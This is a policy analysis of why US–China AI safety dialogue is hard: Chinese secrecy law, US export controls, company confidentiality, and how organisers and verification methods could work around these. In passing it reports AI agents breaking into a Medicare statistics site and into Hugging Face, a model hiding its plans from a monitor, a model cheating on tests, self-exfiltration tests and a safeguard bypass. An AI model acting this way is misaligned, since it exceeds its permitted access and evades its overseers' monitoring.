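The seven former US officials in Kimmel's survey had negotiated with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. They and the six people from Track II or AI safety work rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and on value in reducing serious risks.

The groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable, though the Track II group considered them more urgent. They differed more on feasibility. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and fixing open-source software better than even odds.

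When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel recommends starting with the first three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. Asia Society similarly expects misuse of AI for biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to be among the easiest subjects for a technical exchange, since neither government wants those abilities to spread to third parties. It considers AI-enabled cyberattacks much more sensitive.

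In a group of seven, one former official who changed a rating from 2 to 5 would raise the average by more than 0.4 points, enough to move a middling topic across the line. Chance alone could also produce a result like this one. If former officials as a whole were evenly split on every topic and had to answer yes or no, at least five in a random sample of seven would say yes to any given topic about 23% of the time. Over twelve topics, that makes nearly three apparent successes on average. Even if all seven agreed on something, as many as a third of former officials could plausibly disagree.

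Kimmel's sample wasn't random either, so people with similar experiences may be over-represented. The officials' group included no Chinese officials, so the survey can't show what Beijing would accept. It suggests some sensible topics to try first, but their ranking means very little.

The survey didn't ask about secrecy, which would hinder joint work on software flaws much more than it would hinder another statement on nuclear weapons. Kimmel thinks the software work might benefit from a statement of principles. The former officials evidently did not treat disclosure as the main obstacle, or perhaps hadn't considered the Chinese rules.

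### Missing institutions, chips and mistrust

Asia Society gives the most detailed explanation for the talks' lack of substance. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test frontier models have little power and the powerful agencies lack that knowledge. CAISI, the American testing centre, relies on voluntary agreements with companies. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of Burns's earlier work for Anthropic. Bessent has the president's confidence, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and Bessent's staff is small.

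At least eight Chinese bodies have an interest in the subject, including the internet regulator, several ministries, the intelligence service and the armed forces. None is clearly responsible for judging the risks of frontier models. Mao's answer in October fits this account well, as does the result of the November summit, since leaders can endorse human control without requiring any agency to carry it out. Asia Society warns that such endorsements produce "a channel rather than a process".

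Secrecy law makes the institutional problem worse. Each central body defines the work secrets in its own field, so a warning that drew on information from three ministries might need three clearances. An agency could also use secrecy to keep other agencies out of its area of responsibility. The United States has a similar problem. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which models deserve special attention, so American officials may be unable to tell their Chinese counterparts at what point they would regard a model as dangerous.

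Bargaining over chips is a weaker explanation for what happened in the autumn. If Beijing had been withholding cooperation on safety to get chips, it should have objected when the Americans left chips off the agenda in September, or cancelled the leaders' AI discussion after the new restrictions in November. It apparently did neither. The missing November session could have been a quiet protest against the restrictions, but no official has described it that way.

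Chips could still influence what delegates disclose. Bessent said on 20 November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy with a licence, and guessed that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". A Chinese official who knew this was wrong would have no reason to correct it, because doing so might bring tighter controls. Secrecy law would give that official a respectable excuse for staying silent, but the government could release the figures if it received something worthwhile in return.

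The two governments openly distrusted each other throughout. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about it, and China called the accusation groundless. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, says Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem.

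Distrust can keep a government from sending a warning or believing one. It may not send one if it expects the other side to use the details for propaganda, sanctions or an attack. Secrecy mainly makes warnings harder to believe. If Beijing reported that an escaped agent was under control but withheld the logs, American officials would have to take its word for it. They also couldn't tell whether it withheld the logs because of the law, embarrassment or an intelligence operation.

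Missing institutions and mistrust fit the official record better than the other explanations. The two governments made a joint commitment six days after an American proposal, with no known change in secrecy law, so the law doesn't stop them from agreeing to share information. The law would matter much more after an incident, especially to the engineers who understood what had gone wrong. Only officials would have the authority to call Washington, and they would depend on what the engineers felt safe telling them.

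## Confidentiality and export controls on the Western side

American engineers at AI safety meetings also have to keep some information confidential. Most of it belongs to their employers, but some technical knowledge falls under US export controls, which can treat a conversation with a foreigner as an export. Other Western countries have their own controls, but the American ones matter most because the leading Western AI companies are American and the rules still apply to American technology abroad. For example, a British researcher who has learned an unpublished method from a US company may need the US government's permission to share it.

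### How a conversation becomes an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods and "technology" that have both civilian and military uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product or software. An opinion on whether AI could escape human control isn't technology. A model's score on a safety test probably isn't either, because nobody can build a model from a score.

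Published information is exempt, however technical it is. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, information is published once the public can get it and pass it on freely, for example from a website or at a conference open to anyone interested. A private meeting of thirty invited experts doesn't qualify. But an American academic may send an unpublished manuscript to a Chinese co-author if they intend to make it public.

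The export rules also exempt the results of research that scientists ordinarily publish, until a company decides to keep them private. A safety method that OpenAI keeps private can therefore fall under the rules, while the same method would be exempt if a Berkeley professor planned to publish it.

Telling a foreigner about controlled technology is an export unless an exemption applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* defines "release" to include "oral or written exchanges". An American who explains a controlled method to a Chinese colleague in California has therefore exported it to China.

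Many exports don't need a licence, and most ordinary AI research is probably not on the bureau's list of controlled items. But even unlisted technology can need a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the US government considers a threat. The government added Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020, and Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Both organisations added in 2025 have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Americans can still discuss published work with their scientists, but would probably need a licence to share an unpublished training method.

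Another rule would extend these limits to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays it until 10 January 2027. If it takes effect, an American may have to find out who owns a counterpart's employer before they meet.

Other limits apply to Americans' activities anywhere in the world. Those listed in Part 734 cover certain work for military intelligence agencies and work related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The exemption for published information may not protect an American who uses well-known methods to improve a model for Chinese military intelligence. The State Department has separate rules on weapons and related services.

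### Does advice on safety count?

Part 734 has no exemption for advice on making a model safer, and such advice often also makes the model more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the chatbot better at following ordinary ones.

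Suppose a Chinese engineer mentions that a model keeps cheating on its tests, and an American knows a remedy. If the remedy is in a published paper, the American can explain it. If it is a company's private method, it probably counts as "technology" under export controls, though the American might not need a licence to share it with a civilian company that isn't on the Entity List. If the engineer works for Zhipu, which is on the list, the American would probably need a licence to share the method. If the model is for military intelligence, the American should stop and consult a lawyer.

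The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Advice on making AI models safer is harder to separate from advice on making them more capable.

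### The order that blocked every foreigner

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new regulation formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026. No entry on the list now covers model weights as such. Published weights are free to share, but sending private ones to a company on the Entity List would probably still need a licence.

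The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic not to give any foreigner access to two models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, without a licence. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Officials were worried about a reported way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, and disabled both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

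The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code.

The rules already allow Americans to give foreigners in the United States a program in machine-readable form, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the original code. This counts against a reply the department might make, that a user can copy a model's abilities from its answers through distillation.

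For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign staff would have needed a licence to work on Mythos 5, even to make it safer. A second letter exempted them on 26 June. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department then dropped the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Cybersecurity News (2026) quotes wording from the letter that explicitly includes deemed exports.

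### What companies keep to themselves

Anthropic had kept Mythos from Chinese users before the government became involved. In April 2026 it announced that an earlier version had found previously unknown software flaws, and shared that version with selected organisations so that they could protect their systems. By July this programme had 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

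This leaves Chinese testers at a disadvantage. American testers can download many of the best Chinese models, but Chinese testers can't download Mythos, so they depend more on what its developer chooses to say.

Staff at American companies have complained for years about limits on what they may say. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of very advanced AI and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish (Fortune, 2024). Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, said when he left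 OpenAI in October that it had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024).

The table estimates what a scientist at an American AI company could tell a Chinese counterpart.

| Information | Under US law | Under the employer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A chip count is rarely technology, so the scientist can usually share it | Often confidential unless the company has published it |
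| Capabilities | A general description is usually fine, but instructions for reproducing an ability may need a licence | Confidential for most unreleased models |
| Military applications | Classified details are off limits, and technical help with a weapon may need State Department approval | The customer's contract probably adds limits |
| Evaluation results | Scores are usually fine, but tests on biological or nuclear weapons can contain sensitive material | The scientist needs consent for unpublished results |
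| Incidents | An account of what happened is usually fine, but attack code may not be | The scientist needs consent, and company lawyers may object |

For most of these subjects, the employer's rules are stricter than the law. A company can waive its own rules, so an organiser who wants an American laboratory's test results should usually ask the company first.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the information allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

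A week later, OpenAI publicly defended its decision. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say what the three had shared.

The researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive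 details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality policy while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a policy more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

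For dialogues with China, the effect on other staff may matter more than who was right. METR is an American organisation that OpenAI had invited in. An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR is unlikely to tell a Chinese scientist anything the company hasn't cleared.

### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the site, which is run by another agency, Services Australia. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days later.

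Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. So for up to 54 days, the company may not have known what its agent had done. It then took at least 29 days to send a warning.

The warning went to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, so part of the delay occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and it offered a briefing.

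ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

Nothing in this timeline suggests that a secrecy law delayed OpenAI's warning. Australia is also a close American ally, with no sanctions or trade dispute over AI to make the company cautious. If a Chinese company had taken as long to warn a foreign government, many people would have blamed Chinese secrecy law. The Medicare case shows that slow detection and a company's own caution can delay a warning by nearly three months, even when no secrecy law is involved.

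### The distillation dispute

Lim and Kok report that US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on 8 September 2026. China denied the accusation.

Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation during talks in July as a standard technique. That defense doesn't necessarily contradict the denial, since a government can consider a technique legitimate and still reject an account of how particular companies used it.

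The dispute gives both sides reasons to say less about training. A Chinese engineer who explains where a model's training data came from might supply evidence for American sanctions. Even an innocent company could worry, because developers often train models on text generated by other models, and a foreign official might not believe the company's account of which models it used.

An American engineer who describes how a company detects distillation might help others evade it. The problem is worse for a model's written reasoning. Safety researchers want to read it for signs of deception, but it is also excellent training material for a rival model. An American company may therefore refuse to share that reasoning with a Chinese safety institute that only wants to study how the model misbehaves.

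### How the two systems compare

The maximum penalties in the US and China are closer than one might expect. Anyone who deliberately breaks US export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Economic Espionage Act allows up to 15 years for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. American espionage law, like Chinese law, allows the death penalty in some cases.

The systems differ more in which disclosures can lead to prison. An American who discloses an ordinary unpublished safety result at a workshop would normally risk being fired or sued. In China, the same disclosure could be a crime if a court decided that the result bore on national security, even if nobody had classified it. American espionage law also has unclear limits, since it refers to information about national defence and not only to classified documents. But "national defence" is narrower than the Chinese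 phrase "national security and interests", and much AI safety research falls outside it.

The American rules are also easier to check in advance. The control list and the exemptions are public, and anyone who is unsure whether they need a licence can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security. In China, some lists of secrets are secret, and an individual researcher can't apply for a ruling.

The Anthropic order weakens this advantage. Companies had relied on official opinions about remote access for more than a decade, and a private letter suddenly departed from them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and doesn't publish them. An American engineer could therefore check every public rule and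 still not know about an order to another company.

Company rules can be just as hard to predict. If Korbak's account is right, a researcher can lose their job over contact with an evaluator even when that contact is part of the work.

The clearest difference from China is that lawyers, journalists and customers could all challenge the Anthropic order while it was in force. Bloomberg published the secret letter within four days. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government a week later, and the department withdrew the order a week after that. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, because Anthropic had been working with officials to resolve their concerns. A Chinese newspaper that published a secret order would risk breaking the State Secrets Law.

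Similar pressure exposed the other two cases. The dismissed researchers published their side of the dispute, and an Australian senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages about the Medicare breach. Such scrutiny makes it harder for American companies to keep secrets, though they are still not open.

Chinese companies often release the weights or detailed training methods of their best models. The leading American companies rarely do, but they publish more about dangerous capabilities and failures. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out within two months, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Participants from either country could fairly complain that the other side withholds information their own side shares more freely.

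### Are American restrictions the main obstacle?

Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. On this view, Washington can't expect frank answers from companies it cuts off from chips and accuses of theft. Some American safety advocates also make it easy to see safety as part of the rivalry. In a September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and also warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger".

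Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, replies that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the two subjects should stay separate. They also accept part of the Chinese complaint and warn Washington not to use safety talks to hold back Chinese models or to press China to abandon open ones.

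Two cases give this reply some support. The two governments endorsed the incident channel 18 days after the distillation accusation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements while Western countries restricted exports to the Soviets. These cases show that rivals can cooperate despite export controls, but not that their experts will speak freely.

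China's complaint is most convincing on computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already supplied more than this must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November or face future restrictions. If a Chinese engineer names the foreign data centre where a model was trained, the company could lose its access.

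American policy has made it risky for Chinese laboratories to answer questions about chips honestly. It has much less effect on whether a laboratory can tell foreigners that its unreleased model tried to escape a test. Even if Washington lifted every chip restriction, the laboratory's engineers would still have to worry that a Chinese court might treat the disclosure as intelligence.

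## Ways to design dialogue and joint research around secrecy

Organisers of a safety dialogue can't change Chinese secrecy law or American export controls, but they choose the guests, the questions and the venue. These choices affect how often a participant has to weigh a frank answer against the risk of prosecution. Most advice for organisers was written to address other problems, such as mistrust or the spread of technology to a rival, so it doesn't always lower the legal risk for Chinese participants.

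### Advice for organisers

Guest and colleagues based their 2023 guide on handbooks for Track II diplomacy, on one earlier conference and two series of meetings, and on their own experience, which they call limited. The closest precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons starting in 1957.

Dialogue organizers want participants to treat the meeting as a shared search for the truth rather than a negotiation. Good participants follow the meeting's rules, look beyond official positions and have connections to the groups the organizers hope to influence. Such people are harder to find in China, because those with the best connections are also more likely to hold a classified post or have to defend an official line.

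Guest and colleagues suggest a rule against sharing technical specifics, and perhaps excluding researchers who work on the most advanced models, to avoid spreading ideas for more powerful AI. Excluding those researchers would also considerably reduce the legal risk, since people can't reveal secrets they don't know. But there might then be nobody at the meeting who could answer technical questions, which the 2026 travel controls already make more likely.

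The guide also recommends technical sessions, because technical problems often have right answers that rivals can look for together. Organisers can follow both pieces of advice if the sessions cover only published research.

Guest and colleagues favour neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, which may make both sides more comfortable, but the venue does not change what participants may say under Chinese law. They also suggest breaking a deadlock by moving the question to a small working group, which may help the conversation but makes it easier to work out later who said what.

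Finally, the guide suggests publishing a summary after the meeting. A Chinese participant could show this summary to an employer who asks what the meeting discussed, a benefit the guide doesn't mention. The participant should be able to check the text before publication.

### What the Chatham House Rule protects

Many private dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank that created it. Under the rule, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal who said it, the speaker's affiliation or who else attended.

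The rule therefore protects the speaker's identity and lets the information spread. Suppose a Chinese engineer tells thirty people in Geneva that an unreleased model hid its plans from a monitor. A British participant may then write an article saying that this happened at a Chinese laboratory, without breaking the rule. If the information was a state secret or intelligence, the engineer committed the offence by telling foreigners, whether or not anyone published it. The article would also alert the authorities. If only two Chinese laboratories sent staff to Geneva, investigators would have a short list of suspects. Guest and colleagues doubt that organisers could hide from governments who attended.

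The Chatham House Rule is also only a private promise. Chatham House includes it in the code of conduct for its own members, but this doesn't bind a Chinese court or stop the police from questioning a participant. Organisers can choose stricter terms and hold the meeting off the record. That should keep a remark that discloses a state secret out of the newspapers, but making the remark would still be illegal.

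The rule can still protect a speaker from hostile headlines, and Guest and colleagues point out that people may judge a proposal more fairly if they don't know who made it. It may also make it less likely that anyone discovers a leak, but organisers shouldn't offer this to guests as legal protection.

### What does lower the legal risk

The safest approach is to work from published documents. Chinese officials can't classify what is already public, so organisers can ask each participant to send papers in advance and base the discussion on those. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, drew their list of promising topics from more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. The facilitator can also present awkward facts, such as a foreign institute's published score for a Chinese model, so that the group can discuss what they mean without asking the Chinese guests to confirm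 them.

Kimmel proposes that Washington request public comments on AI, as it did on a new US–China Board of Trade after the May 2026 summit. The request would include a question about early signs of danger in the newest open-weight models. This would work well for American experts, but a Chinese laboratory would take a serious risk by sending unpublished findings to a US government agency, so Beijing would have to run its own consultation.

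Organisers can also send their questions early enough for employers to clear the answers. An official ruling on whether a finding is secret can take four weeks, so six weeks' notice would be sensible. Nobody will have cleared answers to follow-up questions, so organisers could let anyone take a question home and answer it later in writing, or not at all, without giving a reason. The Americans should use this option too, on harmless questions as well as sensitive ones. If only one Chinese engineer uses it, and only when someone mentions cyberattacks, the others will infer that the answer is sensitive.

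Asking how a laboratory tests its models is usually safer than asking what it found. Guest and Williams distinguish between tests for offensive abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, and tests for evasive abilities, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. Testers often try to bring out an ability by training the model further, so instructions for testing an offensive ability can also help someone create it. It is harder to see how a country could use a model's ability to escape its developers as a weapon against a rival. Guest and Williams therefore prefer to share methods of testing for evasive abilities. Chinese law doesn't make this distinction, but these methods should usually have a weaker connection to national security than methods of testing for offensive abilities.

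Discussing methods can still reveal results. Guest and Williams warn that some testing advice only makes sense for models that have reached a certain level, so a scientist who offers it implies that their laboratory has such a model. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests discussing broader approaches to testing when the details are too risky. Sheehan would probably share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary. The principle is reasonable, but nobody can measure either effect that precisely.

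Invented scenarios, like those in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, let participants discuss a crisis without describing a real system. In joint experiments, two teams can download the same open-weight model, run the same test and compare results, so neither has to mention its unreleased models.

However, a new test score is not public just because the model is. If a Chinese tester privately emailed a foreign colleague a model's high score on a cyberattack test, a prosecutor might treat the score as intelligence. The teams could avoid this problem by publishing their results before discussing them, and the Chinese team could start with an American model such as Llama. They should also avoid tests that might find new software flaws, because the Chinese team couldn't share those flaws with the foreign team.

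### What a Chinese host can arrange

A foreign organiser can't apply to a Chinese secrecy office, but a Chinese university that co-hosts the meeting can apply to its own. At Northwest A&F University, for example, a secrecy committee approves foreign exchanges. The committee may be cautious, because the university restricts not only state secrets but also "internal matters" that it considers unsuitable to publish for now.

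The reminder system for foreign scientific exchange covers joint research and document exchange as well as conferences. An experienced host will know which guests must register and can start the paperwork before anyone books a flight.

A host may also be able to get a useful finding declassified. Under Article 21 of the 2015 provisions on scientific secrecy, a secret should lose its classification early if publishing it would no longer harm national security and interests. The body that classified it, or a higher one, decides. Declassification is better for a dialogue than permission to share the secret with foreigners, because anyone can discuss the finding once it is public. Permission to share it requires a confidentiality agreement with the recipients.

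Approval to present material doesn't protect a researcher who goes beyond it. Article 6 of the State Council's implementing regulations (2024) makes staff at organisations that handle secrets directly responsible for secrecy in their own jobs, even though their managers have overall responsibility. An engineer with permission to present a set of slides should therefore be careful when answering questions that go beyond them.

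The Chinese government could help far more than any dialogue host by requiring developers to publish summaries of their safety tests. Under Article 4 of the State Secrets Law, matters that laws and administrative regulations require to be public should be made public, and Article 5 of the implementing regulations forbids organisations to classify them. Such a rule would give Chinese scientists test results that they could safely discuss anywhere.

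### Choosing a topic for joint research

Castro (2025) argues in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* that the two countries don't need shared laws for joint research, incident reporting or red-teaming. That is true, but each country's existing laws still determine what its researchers can share with the other side.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui, Conor McGurk and others, offers a framework for choosing topics. It asks four questions about a proposed project:

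- Could it advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere?
- Could it help a rival's capabilities more than one's own?
- Could it expose sensitive information about other important technology?
- Could it give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They apply these questions to four areas of research and find that verification and protocols are the easiest for rivals to share. Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true, and protocols are agreed procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents. The framework doesn't cover secrecy law, so the last column of the table adds the Chinese rules that seem most likely to cause trouble.

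| Area | Main risks in the framework | Likely problem under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Partners may learn about each other's hardware and security, or hide a backdoor | Data on chips may be trade secrets, and national totals may be state secrets |
| Protocols | Few, because they mostly record what both sides know. Governments may try to turn them to their own advantage | A regulator's unpublished draft may be a work secret |
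| Shared infrastructure | General-purpose tools and computers can also help build more powerful models | Sending data or controlled technology abroad may need approval |
| Evaluations | Methods for bringing out a dangerous ability can help to create it | Unpublished results may be trade secrets or intelligence |

Suppose a Chinese university and a British one want to build software that checks how much computing a company used to train a model.

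The project is unlikely to advance AI capabilities, because measuring a training run doesn't improve the model. It also need not help one country much more than the other if they agree beforehand exactly what the software will measure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

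Exposure of sensitive information is a bigger problem. The developers might need to know in detail how a chip works, and an inspector who visits a data centre might see its security systems. The universities could reduce this risk by designing a tool that doesn't depend on the details of any one chip and developing it on a small open-weight model and chips that anyone can buy.

Either side might also hide a backdoor in the software so that its government could fake the results later. This fear is plausible. Xiao reports that a Chinese vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools openly and paying people to find flaws in them.

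The 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities could complicate this remedy. If the tool counts as a network product and the Chinese university as one of its makers, the university would have to report each new flaw to the industry ministry within two days. Chinese intelligence might then learn how to fool the tool before anyone fixes the flaw. The universities should settle who counts as the maker before they offer rewards, and governments shouldn't rely on early versions of the tool.

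When it approves the project, the Chinese university should also get written confirmation that the work is unclassified. Under Article 34 of the 2015 provisions, a classified project needs a secrecy review before any cooperation with foreigners and in principle can't employ people from abroad. If the project were classified later, the British partners could lose access to their own work.

A much more ambitious proposal, in Lawfare, is for the United States and China to set up and run the world's best AI laboratory together, so that both would get the most powerful systems at the same time. Scientists couldn't do this on their own, and the two governments would have to write special rules for it. Nearly everything the laboratory discovered would affect China's technological competitiveness, which is one of China's grounds for classifying information, and many of the Americans' daily conversations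 with Chinese colleagues could count as exports under US law.

### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A company may be willing to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed limit but not to show anyone its data or model. Several techniques could let it prove this without revealing either.

The simplest method starts with digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file. In practice, no one can change the file without changing its fingerprint, or work out a large, unpredictable file from the fingerprint alone. During training, the company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspector a fingerprint of each copy and of the data used in between. Afterwards, the inspector picks some intervals at random, and a trusted computer reruns the training in those intervals and checks that each saved copy follows from the one before.

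If the company divided the run into 1,000 intervals and faked 50 of them, checking 60 at random would catch it about 95% of the time. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, the check would take about 160,000 chip-hours, or $320,000 at the rent DeepSeek assumed. But if the company had faked only one interval, the same check would catch it 6% of the time. Rerunning a calculation on AI chips often gives slightly different numbers, so the inspector also has to allow some error, which a clever cheat could exploit.

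A zero-knowledge proof would avoid rerunning anything. The company produces a mathematical proof that it followed the stated steps on the fingerprinted data. The inspector can check the proof quickly but learns nothing about the data except that the claim is true. Producing the proof can take far more computing than the original calculation, which is a serious drawback when that calculation is the training of a frontier model.

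A trusted test facility is useful when both sides have information they want to keep secret. For example, a British institute may want to keep its test questions about biological weapons secret, while a Chinese company wants to protect its model. They could load the questions and the model into a sealed computer that releases only the final score. Both sides would have to trust the computer and the people who guard it.

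Bucknall and colleagues reviewed the state of these methods in April 2025. The last column of the table gives the approval a company in China would probably need.

| Method | Readiness in April 2025 | Probable Chinese approval |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs and other checks on training | Early research | The company's consent, and state approval if the model belongs to a classified project |
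| Chips that record their own use | At an early stage, and they would need protection from tampering | Probably a government decision, since inspectors would need access to data centres |
| Sealed test environments | Early demonstrations that they can keep test questions private | As for training checks, and possibly an export licence if the computer is abroad |
| Mathematical proof that a model always behaves safely | Inadequate for language models and complex agents | The company's consent, but there is little to approve yet |

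Even a perfect proof discloses the result it proves. If an unreleased model failed a cyberattack test, that result isn't public and plainly bears on national security, so a Chinese court could treat it as intelligence even though the inspector never saw the model. If every large company proved how much computing it had used, the combined figures might also become a state secret.

The techniques should still make approval easier to get, because officials can know beforehand exactly what foreigners will learn. An official who lets an engineer attend a two-day workshop can't predict what the engineer will say, but a sealed test might have only two possible outputs, pass and fail.

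None of these methods can find a training run that the company never declared. To find one, governments would need to know where the chips are. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup.

### Are the safe topics worth discussing?

Critics could object that topics safe enough for everyone to discuss are not worth an international meeting. Without evidence from unreleased systems, participants can't learn from a dialogue whether the other side's newest model has become dangerous.

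Some of the remaining topics are still useful. Guest and Williams recommend studying how AI systems from different developers interact, which no country can fully study alone. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when fairly simple trading programs reacted to one another and share prices plunged. They also suggest work on anomaly detection, which warns operators when a system behaves strangely but does little to make the system more powerful.

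Sheehan thinks such talks also reveal how well the other side understands a risk. An official can claim to take a danger "very seriously", but a long conversation often shows whether anyone on that side has thought about how to test for it. Learning this doesn't require trust or secret data, though a well-prepared delegation might make its country's laboratories look better than they are.

Early meetings may also make later cooperation easier. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that earlier contacts helped the United States share permissive action links for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other conditions favoured it. These are only a few cases, and poor relations could explain both the lack of contact and the failure to share.

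The objection is therefore right about current information on frontier models but less convincing about methods and relationships. To judge whether a dialogue is worthwhile, organisers could ask participants six months later what they had done differently because of it.

### Who controls the agenda?

When officials clear questions in advance, they can remove those that are embarrassing as well as those that touch on secrets. If a Chinese company's model had behaved deceptively toward its testers, an official could strike out the topic to protect the company's reputation without having to explain why. Participants may also read out approved answers instead of having the open-minded discussion that Guest and colleagues want. Company lawyers can have the same effect on the American side.

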